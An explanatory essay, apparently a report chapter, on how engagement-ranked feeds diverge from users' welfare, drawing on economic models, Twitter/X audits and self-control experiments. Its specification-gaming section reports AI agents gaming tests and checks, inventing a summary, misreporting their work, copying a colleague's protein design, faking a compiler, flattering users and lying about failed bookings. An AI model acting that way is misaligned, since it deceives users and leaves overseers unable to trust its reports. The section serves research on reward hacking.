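| Quality and tricks | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.65 | 2 | 0 |

The last two items cost the same to make, but the one with tricks gets three times the engagement, so the system recommends it. Its creator invested in quality only to keep the viewer from leaving. More tricks require more quality to make up for them, so Immorlica and colleagues predict that tricks and quality will tend to appear together, and that even good work will come with clickbait titles.

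The viewer can end up worse off than with random recommendations. If the platform picked at random from everything acceptable, creators would gain nothing by spending money on quality or tricks, so they would make the first item in the table, which is worth 1 to the viewer. When creators compete for engagement, they make items that are better made but worth less than that. An engineer who tested the ranking on the existing catalogue would miss this, because the harm comes from what creators make in response to it.

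In the model, making tricks harder to use can lower the average quality of what people watch, because creators who use fewer tricks need less quality to make up for them. The model also predicts that ranking by quality can produce more engagement than ranking by engagement once creators have adapted, but a platform can't always observe quality.

The researchers looked for the predicted link between quality and tricks in Milli and colleagues' survey of 1,730 Twitter users. They used the anger readers perceived in a tweet to measure tricks, and its number of likes to measure quality. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This is weak evidence for the link because likes are themselves a form of engagement, so the same correlation could also arise if angry tweets attracted more likes whatever their quality.

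The model may also understate the harm because its viewers know what an item is worth to them before they watch it, so a misleading title can't deceive them.

### Streams without listeners

Fraudsters can raise engagement without attracting an audience. Music services generally pay royalties according to how often people play a track, so someone who uploads music and has software play it repeatedly can collect money meant for musicians. Cheap AI-generated music makes it easy to spread the fake plays over a huge number of tracks.

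The streaming service Deezer reports receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which on peak days is more than half of all deliveries (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). These tracks account for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams, and Deezer found that up to 85 per cent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. If that proportion still held, genuine listening to them would be as little as 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of all streams.

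Fake plays exploit the proxy without exploiting any human bias, because nobody is listening. The musicians who share the royalties lose money directly. Listeners would also suffer if a recommender treated the fake plays as evidence of popularity and began to suggest the tracks. Their reactions might not correct the error quickly, since 97 per cent of people in a Deezer-commissioned survey could not tell AI-generated songs from a human-made one.

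Deezer withholds royalties for streams it identifies as fraudulent. It also keeps tracks it detects as AI-generated out of its recommendations, and had removed more than 42 million of them by August 2026. It plans to let users exclude these tracks from their search results by the end of the year. Excluding them also removes music that some people enjoy, and it works only as long as the detector keeps up with new music generators. Wendel notes that Deezer also licenses the detector to other companies, so it has a commercial interest in how large the problem appears.

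## How this compares with specification gaming

Software that streams songs to an empty room raises the play count without giving anyone the enjoyment that the count is meant to measure. AI researchers have collected many cases of AI systems doing something similar by themselves. They call it specification gaming when a system satisfies its objective as literally written but misses what its designer intended. When a system learns the behaviour from a training reward, they often call it reward hacking.

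The best-known example of specification gaming comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes training an agent by reinforcement learning to play CoastRunners, a video game about finishing a boat race quickly. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for getting round the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would go with a fast finish. But the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20 per cent more on average than human players.

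The points for targets rewarded steps towards a goal. Designers add such rewards because they make learning easier, but they can also change which behaviour earns the most reward (Google DeepMind, 2020). Clicks had a similar role in YouTube's early recommender, since clicking on a video is only a step towards enjoying it.

### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as a way of ranking a feed. A proxy and a goal are hackable if the available policies include two, π and π′, for which

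proxy(π) < proxy(π′) and goal(π) > goal(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then improves the proxy and damages the goal. Session length (the proxy) and welfare (the goal) meet this definition in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of self-control. In the earlier example, a stronger pull towards one more item lengthened sessions from five items to nine and cut welfare from 5 to 1.

A proxy can leave something out without being hackable. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans a house with three equally important rooms. If its reward covers only the attic and the bedroom, no change that raises the reward can make the house dirtier overall. If the reward covers only the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning both other rooms. In this example, an omission is safe when the omitted rooms together matter no more than any single included room. A feed's formula would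 have trouble meeting that standard, since it omits sleep, work and mood.

Even a proxy that ranks every design correctly can be hackable. Suppose a company has three feed designs, with average sessions of 4, 5 and 9 items and welfare of 1, 4 and 5, so that designs with longer sessions also have greater welfare. If the company shows each visitor the first or third design with equal probability, sessions average 6.5 items and welfare averages 3, so sessions are longer than with the second design but users are worse off. Skalse and colleagues prove that once policies can include random choices like this, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the goal does, or if either the proxy or the goal gives every policy the same value. Useful unhackable proxies exist when the system can choose only from a limited set of policies.

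Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider this standard too restrictive, because almost every real proxy fails it. They start from an existing policy under which the proxy correlates with the goal, and define reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the goal lower than under that policy. For example, suppose a company's present feed has a pull of 0.5, which gives the user in the earlier example a welfare of 4, and longer visits to this feed tend to be better for the user. If the company maximises session length, the pull rises to 5/6 and welfare falls to zero, which counts as reward hacking. A change that raised welfare from 4 to 4.5 would not count, even if another feed could have reached 6. They propose penalising a system for moving far from the existing policy, with a larger penalty when the correlation is weaker.

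### What tests of AI agents found in 2026

Specification gaming is now common in AI systems that people use for work. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested leading models, mostly from 2025, in eight settings. In one, a model had to summarise several articles, but one file was empty, and the model could pass an automatic check by inventing a summary. In another, a model working in customer service had to give every customer a link for rating the conversation. The researchers measured how much more often it withheld the link from angry customers than from satisfied ones.

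Every model gamed its instructions at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often and two Claude models least. In each of four pairs of models compared before and after reinforcement learning, the later model gamed its instructions more often, by 32 to 170 per cent. Telling models not to use a particular exploit reduced the rate, but not to zero.

Newer agents have more tools and more opportunities to cheat. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, gave nine agents difficult assignments in ten categories, with a way to cheat available. In one assignment, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess its abilities. After seven rejected designs, it found a colleague's submission, wrote that using it would misrepresent its own capabilities, and opened the file in the next step. In the main comparison, published in September, overall cheating rates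 ranged from 11.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 per cent for Grok 4.7. The assignments were built to tempt agents, so these rates don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted exploits in text games and found an average cheating rate of 17.2 per cent across twelve models. Most models cheated more as the puzzles got harder.

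Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, instead measure the distance between the proxy and the goal. They asked coding agents to build 30 programs, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A second set, which they never saw, checked whether the features worked together, as the instructions required. The measure is a subtraction:

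gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. The 90th-percentile gap between the two pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that only looked up memorised test inputs.

Not all of that gap is gaming. An agent that honestly tries to build a database but fails to make its parts work together will also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues found larger gaps in weaker models, while Phan and colleagues found that earlier models cheated less than current ones. This may be because weaker models write worse programs but look for shortcuts less often. A feed can likewise have a gap between engagement and welfare because it exploits its users, or because it is bad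 at finding what they would value.

### Coding agents and feeds

| | Coding agent | Engagement-ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the objective? | The lab that trains the model and the customer who sets the task | The company that runs the feed |
| What does the optimising? | A model, during training and on the task | A ranking model, staff who run A/B tests, and creators |
| Where is the weakness? | In the tests or the computer system | In the user's habits and self-control |
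| Is there a hidden check of the goal? | Often: tests that the agent can't see, or trying out the program | Rarely: surveys come closest |
| Who loses? | Usually the customer | Usually the user, sometimes other people |
| Who has reason to repair it? | The customer, and a lab that wants to keep the customer | The user, and the company if users leave |

A weakness in software is usually easier to repair than one in human behaviour. Once a developer adds the missing test or removes the exposed file, that exploit stops working for every agent. A company can't remove people's tendency to keep watching after midnight and can only change how its feed responds to it. The tendency also varies between people and by time of day, so a feed that is harmless for most users may be very bad for some.

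Hidden tests are harder to reproduce for a recommender than they seem. YouTube asks viewers to rate videos, but it also uses their answers to train its ranking, which is like showing the coding agent the hidden tests. A better check would ask about something the ranking was not optimised to raise, such as whether people thought a week later that they had spent their time well. Staff would have to keep the answers out of the training data and avoid using them to choose settings.

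A company could not subtract those answers from minutes watched, because the units differ, but it could look at its A/B tests, each of which compares two policies. When engagement rises and welfare falls in a test, the two policies fit Skalse and colleagues' definition. The proportion of tests with this result would show how often engagement misleads the company in practice.

### Chatbots trained to please

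Chatbots that companies tune on users' approval fall between these two cases. AI labs train them by reinforcement learning, as they do coding agents, but the chatbots exploit a weakness in people, who tend to like being agreed with. Researchers call the resulting flattery and agreement sycophancy.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that staff had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

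OpenAI's automatic tests looked good but did not measure sycophancy, and users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had not trained the model on these testers' impressions, so they served as a hidden check, which correctly signalled a problem. The company released the model anyway because of the users' response, and later said this was the wrong call. It finished the release on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all.

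The repair took days, whereas Facebook took years to stop rewarding angry reactions. One reason may be that all users had the same flattering chatbot and could compare their experiences. A feed shows each person different posts, which makes a pattern harder to notice. A chatbot that flattered only a few people would also be harder to notice, and *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows how training could produce one.

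Researchers trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal. Most rated sensible advice highly, but 2 per cent rated encouragement highly. The model learned to recognise these users from background information supplied with each conversation, and it encouraged them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity hardly changed.

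Attempts to prevent such behaviour worked only partly. In another setting, a booking assistant learned to claim that it had made a booking when the booking system had failed, because users gave it bad ratings when it admitted the failure. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of their trips. A recommender's user tampering also arises without anyone asking for it, and Williams and colleagues point out that recommenders and the assistant have similar incentives. But the users in their experiments were all simulated, and the researchers decided in advance which ones would reward bad advice.

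The vulnerable 2 per cent may not always be the same people, because someone who would normally reject bad advice may accept it when it sounds expert or urgent. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that people's susceptibility to a manipulative chatbot varied with how it framed its messages, and that appeals to authority and emotion had the largest effects. Some effects were still present a week later.

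Evidence from real users suggests that people can approve of conversations that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations with user ratings, those with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-ups than the baseline. Some people sent messages that Claude had written for them and regretted it, saying "it wasn't me". The ratings come only from people who chose to give one, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some users may want to defer to the chatbot.

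Long conversations can also be a bad sign. In the chat logs analysed in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations went on for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, whether it came from the person or the chatbot. The romance may not have caused the extra length, since people who become attached to a chatbot would probably talk to it for longer anyway. But a company that trained its chatbot to prolong conversations would reward these messages either way.

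Sycophancy has persisted after the GPT-4o update. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that a chatbot was flattering and agreeable on average across 30 decision tasks. CheatBench also measures how far a model shifts its probability estimates towards the user's view. A model that says 60 per cent to a neutral user and 64 per cent to one who hopes for the event has moved a tenth of the way to certainty. The models' average shifts ranged from 9 to 35 per cent of the available distance. Grok 4.7, which cheated most overall, moved 11 per cent, about as far as Claude Opus 5.5, which cheated least. With nine models this is weak evidence, but it suggests that training a model not to exploit software may not stop it from exploiting people.

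### Design error or business model?

Researchers who study reward hacking tend to count recommenders as an example of it. Laidlaw and colleagues cite them as systems whose hand-designed objectives have made users' experience worse. On this view, the designers wanted to serve users but chose a proxy that failed, like the benevolent platform in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. On the rival view, the objective works as intended because it brings in the attention that the company sells, while people outside the company bear the losses, so the fault is in the company's incentives.

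The definitions of specification gaming don't settle whether engagement-optimised recommenders are an example of it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues define it as high-scoring behaviour that "a model's developers or users" did not intend, which could include a feed's behaviour when it pleases developers but harms users. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on the goal we choose. Session length is hackable as a proxy for users' welfare, but may not be as a proxy for advertising revenue if revenue rises in step with time spent.

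*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of the chatbot behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's stated aim was to increase engagement, both how regularly people used the characters and how much they used them when they did. The team couldn't train the chatbot directly on those measures, so it trained a reward model that scores replies mainly by how engaging human reviewers would find them. Meta also screened replies for safety and tracked faults such as needless refusals and a preachy tone.

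Version 12 of Meta's model gamed the reward model. The reward model rated its replies higher than those of the previous version 70.7 per cent of the time on users' conversations, well above the usual 50 to 65 per cent. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, rated them higher only 43.7 per cent of the time. The replies were also full of emojis, and use per active user fell by 2.9 per cent in the A/B test. This was ordinary specification gaming, and Meta responded by limiting how hard later versions could optimise the reward model. But Meta's goal was engagement, so version 11, which had raised use per active user by 18.2 per cent, counted as a success whether or not people had wanted to talk to the characters for longer.

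Pinterest uses similar standards. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) judges a new recommender by successful sessions, total time spent and retention. It supports the use of successful sessions by showing that they correlate with retention, which is the final proxy in the chain.

Most of the known repairs don't help us decide which view is right, because they didn't reduce engagement. A company that cared only about profit would have made the same changes as one that cared about its users. Examples include YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos, Facebook's change to the angry reaction and Meta's repair of its chatbot.

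Changes that would help users but reduce engagement can help distinguish design error from bad incentives. If companies usually make such changes once they have good evidence of harm, design error is the more likely cause. The same is true if subscription services and non-profit platforms do as much harm as those funded by advertising. If companies have the evidence and keep the old ranking, or fix flaws that cost them money much faster than those that harm only users, their incentives are more likely to be at fault.

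There is little public evidence about such cases. OpenAI withdrew a model that its test users had liked, which is consistent with a design error, though the company also had its reputation to protect. Mark Zuckerberg's reluctance in 2020 to limit Facebook's boost to reshared posts looks like the result of incentives. But the limit risked lowering Facebook's measure of meaningful social interactions, and Zuckerberg may have believed that keeping that measure high was good for users.

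Companies' own A/B tests could provide much better evidence. An outsider would need to know which version the company released after each test in which engagement and users' considered judgements moved in opposite directions. A company would have a good claim to have made an honest mistake if it mostly released the version its users judged better, but not if it mostly released the more engaging version despite knowing the survey results.

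## Do ranked feeds show people what they say they want?

Outsiders rarely see the results of companies' A/B tests, but they can ask volunteers for a copy of their feeds and survey them about the posts. Researchers have done this on Twitter, now X, to find out whether a feed ranked by engagement gives people what they say they want.

### The Twitter audit

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected 1,730 sets of answers from 806 American Twitter users, some of whom took part more than once. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had picked for each participant, and hid the page while it did so. The researchers also fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then answered questions about the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one when they used Twitter.

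The chronological tweets show what people would get from their choice of accounts alone. Comparing the algorithm's tweets with these can't settle whether the algorithm serves people badly, because someone may follow a politician specifically for the angry posts, and an algorithm that picked those out would be serving that person well. Asking people about each tweet tests this possibility. The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the chronological ones in standard deviations (SD), the typical spread within the chronological timeline.

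| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Partisanship, political tweets | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

If ratings followed a bell curve, a participant would prefer the algorithm's tweet to a chronological one about 52 times in 100, or 45 times in 100 if both were political. That is a poor result against a timeline that sorts only by recency, especially as Twitter had found in its own experiments that the algorithm kept people on the service longer. Participants also said the algorithm's political tweets made them feel worse about the other side.

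Anger may not be the only reason people disliked the political tweets. About 62 per cent of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent in the chronological timeline. But the algorithm's choices also came from the reader's political opponents more often (16 per cent, compared with 11 per cent), and some readers would rate an opponent's tweet badly even if it was polite.

Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the same tweets. They gave each tweet 1 point if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten with the most points. This timeline was less angry, partisan and hostile than the algorithm's. But nearly all the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other side. Hostility towards the participant's own side fell, while hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. A feed ranked this way might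 be more pleasant mainly because it is more one-sided.

The researchers found a partial remedy in breaking ties between tweets with equal points by favouring those without hostility. This greatly reduced hostile content without giving readers more from their own side. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to work with, half of them chosen by the engagement algorithm. A larger pool might have contained courteous tweets from the other side that readers would welcome. Nobody used the new timeline, so the researchers couldn't observe how people would have behaved on it.

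The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The algorithm also influenced the chronological timeline, since people tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has already shown them.

### Posts that conflict with people's values

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared feeds with people's general values instead of their opinions of particular posts. They recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants completed a questionnaire on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and hedonism. The researchers used a language model to label the values that posts expressed, then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach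 the "For You" feed. They called those values amplified.

They ranked the 19 values by their importance to each person and again by how strongly the algorithm amplified them. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two orders are identical, −1 that one reverses the other, and 0 that they are unrelated. The average for amplification was −0.15, so the algorithm had a weak tendency to amplify values that people ranked lower. The table shows the same measure for other sets of posts.

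| Posts compared with the person's values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| All posts from followed accounts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Posts the algorithm amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the person liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the person reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the person replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed, liked and reposted accounts and posts that broadly suited their values. Replies were different, presumably because people often reply to argue. Epstein and colleagues suggest that the algorithm learned from these replies to show people more posts they would argue with, which is plausible given how heavily Twitter's formula had weighted replies. *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Stanford HAI's own account of the study, goes further and says that people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The table contradicts this, since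 likes and reposts went to posts people agreed with and replies made up only 6.8 per cent of engagement.

The study's evidence for the reply explanation is thin. The researchers recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people over 24 hours, of which only about 65 would have been replies, and they acknowledge that they did not test the cause. Better support came from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. He responded to the study by confirming that predicted replies had been the largest cause of people seeing ragebait (posts designed to anger them) and that X had known this, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He also said that the July boost for replies to friends' posts had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. He described the boost as 15-fold, but the published weights imply a fourfold one.

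A repeat of the study found a similar mismatch for Democrats (−0.20) but a slight match for Republicans (0.04), so the result for Republicans is uncertain. The averages also seem to use one set of amplification estimates for all users. If so, they compare each person's values with what the algorithm does for users in general, and a particular person's feed could fit their values better or worse. The algorithm amplified tradition, security and obedience to rules, and demoted caring and dependability, which would look like a mismatch for anyone who put caring first.

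Values are also an imperfect guide to what people want to read. Someone who cares most about kindness may still want news of a border dispute, even if the posts about it mostly express concern for security. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) re-ranked participants' Twitter feeds by values the participants chose. Participants could tell the re-ranked feed from the engagement-ranked one, though less easily when they had combined several values. Being able to tell the feeds apart doesn't show that they preferred the one ranked by their values.

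### Feeds that young adults designed

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) had 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 each build a news feed for a fictional person. Participants chose one of three people, such as a young conservative, and described the values that person's feed should follow. They then selected and ordered posts from a set of 15 real Facebook posts. The researchers compared each feed with one that ranked the same posts by their total engagement on Facebook.

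The comparison used rank-biased overlap (RBO), which measures how similar two ordered lists are. It takes the share of posts that the lists have in common among their first one, first two, first three and so on, and combines these shares:

RBO = (1 − s) × (A₁ + sA₂ + s²A₃ + …)

A₁ is the share of posts the two feeds have in common at the first position, A₂ the share among the first two, and so on. The constant s lies between 0 and 1 and makes each further position count for less. Identical feeds score 1, and feeds with no posts in common score 0. If s is 0.9 and two long feeds differ only in the order of their first two posts, they score 0.90. If they differ only in the order of their second and third posts, they score 0.955, because differences near the top count for more.

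The participants' feeds resembled the engagement-ranked feed less than randomly ordered feeds did, by about 0.67 SD, so people must have tended to move the most engaging posts down or remove them. They mostly put trustworthy sources first, and said that accuracy and a balance of views mattered more than entertainment.

This is weaker evidence of what people want for themselves than it sounds. Participants designed a feed for somebody else, after the researchers had asked them to think about values, and a person might put a fact-check at the top of someone else's feed but skip it in their own. The engagement-ranked feed was also the same for everyone, whereas real feeds adapt to the user.

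Kim and colleagues also excluded four people who showed no gap between their behaviour and their stated preferences, because they wanted to study how people explain the gap. Their test for a gap was easy to meet. In a survey, people had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. Anyone who reacted to a low-quality post but gave that kind of post one coin or none counted as having a gap. An equal division would give each post 1.25 coins, so giving a post one coin is weak evidence that someone wanted to avoid it.

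Four of the 20 built feeds much like the engagement-ranked one. Two had decided to think like a social media company. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but did not know which news sources were reliable, a problem any system based on stated preferences would have to deal with.

### Can we trust what people say they want?

Economists distrust stated preferences partly because they worry that people give the answers they think a researcher wants. People may also describe the reader they would like to be. These biases could explain the main political finding of the Twitter audit. The political tweets the algorithm selected were angrier, and people may enjoy anger but be embarrassed to ask for it. If participants were hiding a taste for it, their answers would make the ranking look bad even if it served them well.

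The timeline built from their answers gives some reason to doubt this. People who wanted to look good would presumably have rejected hostile tweets about their opponents along with the rest, yet such tweets remained about as common as before. Participants were apparently willing to admit to some unattractive tastes, though they may be less frank about others. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with Agan and colleagues' research on Facebook, where ranking by stated preference reduced the share of posts from people's own racial or religious group. They suggest that political loyalty may be a more deliberate preference than racial or religious loyalty. Another possible explanation is that people are more ashamed of racial or religious loyalty and hide it.

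Kim and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by having participants choose for fictional people, so that nobody had to defend their own habits. This reduces the pressure to look good, but it measures what participants think others ought to see rather than what they want to see themselves.

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) instead tested what happens when a recommender acts on people's ideals. They first asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 articles, and how much they ideally wanted to. They used the answers to train one model to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones. The ideal model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual model was more likely to recommend a story about a celebrity paternity scandal.

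In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 of the articles. The researchers randomly assigned each person either a recommendation from one of the models or a random article. Everyone then read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen it. The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models recommended different articles. Ratings are on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
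|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Likely to use the service again | 3.3 | 3.5 |

People given the ideal recommendations also said they would pay 19 per cent more for the service, so their ideals predicted something about how they judged the article afterwards. But someone who wants to be the kind of person who reads about pensions may also want to report that reading about pensions did them good. Participants didn't actually have to pay, and they had no chance to come back the next day. Judged by mood, the recommendation that attracted more clicks was better.

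An idealised answer can still be right. If we judge a feed by what people would choose on reflection, their aspirations are part of what we are trying to measure. But a feed of worthy articles does little good if people close it and open a more tempting app, as in Anwar and colleagues' documentary example. Stating preferences also takes effort. *Compass* notes that only a small fraction of people build their own feeds on platforms that let them. Most people may be content with what they get, or they may find the tools too much trouble.

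Engagement and people's answers are both imperfect measures, but they have different errors. The Twitter audit and Khambatta and colleagues' experiment show that engagement misses something people say they care about. The experiment also shows that a recommender can learn to predict it. Neither study shows that a feed ranked by people's answers would leave them better off after a month of use.

### Weight-loss videos and body positivity

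A few unwanted posts in a feed may do little harm, since skipping one takes about a second. They matter more if people find them hard to skip or feel worse after seeing them. The economists Hannah Solheim and Nancy Wang are studying a case where both could happen.

*Social Media, Body Image, and Economic Decisions* (Solheim and Wang, 2024), an entry in a public registry of planned experiments, describes a field experiment on TikTok with a planned sample of 875 young women. The experiment randomly assigns them to watch creators of particular body sizes and follows them for eight weeks. A second entry, *Algorithms and Parasitic Content on Social Media* (Solheim and Wang, 2026), reports from this experiment that algorithms suggest more weight-loss content to users who show an interest in body positivity, the movement that encourages people to accept their bodies as they are. The entry gives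 no figures, so we can't yet tell how large the effect is or how the researchers measured it.

Other research makes the finding believable. A 2026 review, *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, describes a study by Griffiths and colleagues of more than a million videos from users' own TikTok records. TikTok showed users with eating disorders more dieting videos and more videos promoting eating disorders. Their likes did not account for the difference, but time spent watching might. Young people with eating disorders interviewed for *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’* described watching one video and then being unable to escape similar ones, and the researchers named one of their themes "Morbid Curiosity". A system that relies on watch time can't easily distinguish morbid curiosity from enjoyment.

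Meta found a similar pattern on Instagram, according to an internal document described in Reuters' *Instagram pushes more 'eating disorder content' to vulnerable teens, finds Meta* (2025). Teenagers who said Instagram regularly made them feel bad about their bodies saw over three times as much content related to eating disorders as other teenagers. Meta's researchers stressed that this did not prove Instagram caused the bad feelings. Teenagers who already felt bad may have looked at such posts for longer and so been shown more of them.

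Solheim and Wang registered a laboratory experiment to measure the harm directly, with at least 1,000 women aged 18 to 26. Participants first say how much they would pay to exclude weight-loss, body-positive and other kinds of videos. The researchers carry out a small fraction of these choices, which gives participants a reason to answer honestly and partly addresses the objection to stated preferences. Participants then spend ten minutes with a stream of TikTok videos, which they can skip or replay, and afterwards answer questions about their mood and body image. The researchers randomly assign the mix of videos in each stream.

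The registry lists no results. If women who would pay to avoid weight-loss videos skip them quickly, the videos take up little of their time and a recommender could learn to stop showing them. But if these women watch the videos for as long as everyone else does, a system that ranks by watch time will keep recommending them.

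## How much use is unwanted, and what people gain by stopping

Paying for software that locks you out of a feed is stronger evidence of what you want from it than what you tell a researcher, which you may exaggerate. Allcott and colleagues gave people that opportunity in their experiment on phone use, which ran from March to July 2020. Besides the payments that showed use to be habit-forming, the experiment let participants limit their own future use, as a measure of self-control.

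### Limits that people set for themselves

The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for an average of 153 minutes a day in total. The researchers gave a random 60 per cent of participants a tool that closed an app once it reached a daily limit. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, so people had to set their limits in advance. Depending on their version of the tool, people who reached a limit could get more time immediately, after a wait of up to 20 minutes, or not at all.

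Nobody was required or paid to set a limit, but 89 per cent set limits that would have reduced their earlier use, and 78 per cent still had such limits in the last three weeks of the study. Over 12 weeks, the group with the limit-setting tool used the six apps (counting browsers as one) for 22 minutes a day less than the group without it, a 16 per cent reduction. They spent roughly half of the time they saved on other apps. Someone who always stuck to their plans would have no use for the tool, but people were willing to give up $4.20 on average to keep it for three weeks.

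The surveys asked people how much time they wanted to spend on each app and encouraged them to set limits to match. At the start, only 23 per cent were moderately or very interested in limits, and 42 per cent said they used their phone the right amount. Allcott and colleagues expect that simply offering the tool would have had a smaller effect.

An offer of $2.50 for each hour given up reduced participants' use by 39 per cent, so they must have valued more than a third of their time on these apps at less than $2.50 an hour. People may give up a minor pleasure for a small sum without ever having regretted it, so this time was not necessarily unwanted.

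### How the model gets to 31 per cent

The researchers' best-known figure, that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of use, is about twice the fall in use they observed. It comes from a model in which use depends on what the apps are worth to a person, on habit, and on temptation, a pull that people feel at the time but would not have chosen in advance. The researchers assume that the limits removed all temptation, so they treat the fall of 24.3 minutes a day in the first three weeks as the direct effect of temptation.

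Those minutes also build habit. The paid group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, and over the next three weeks its use was still 19 minutes a day lower. An extra minute a day in one three-week period therefore adds about 0.34 minutes a day (19/56) in the next. From how the effect then faded, the researchers calculate that the same minute adds another 0.10 in the period after that and less in each later one, for a total of about 0.49.

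If temptation disappeared, use would first fall by 24.3 minutes. The weaker habit would then take off another 12, which would weaken the habit further, and so on:

24.3 × (1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + …) = 24.3 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

That is 31 per cent of 153 minutes, but the limits never reduced use by 48 minutes. If habits worked as the model assumes, the effect of the limits should have grown from week to week. Instead it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes by the end. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest people's motivation may have faded, or habits may respond differently to limits than to payments. The 16 per cent is therefore the more reliable figure. The true share could still be higher than 31 per cent, because limits that people can override probably don't remove all temptation. Adjusting the sample to resemble American adults also raises the estimate.

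Individuals differ widely from the average. In their 2026 policy brief, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. The main effects were similar for participants under 30, but the study included nobody under 18. It also took place early in the pandemic, before short videos spread to most platforms.

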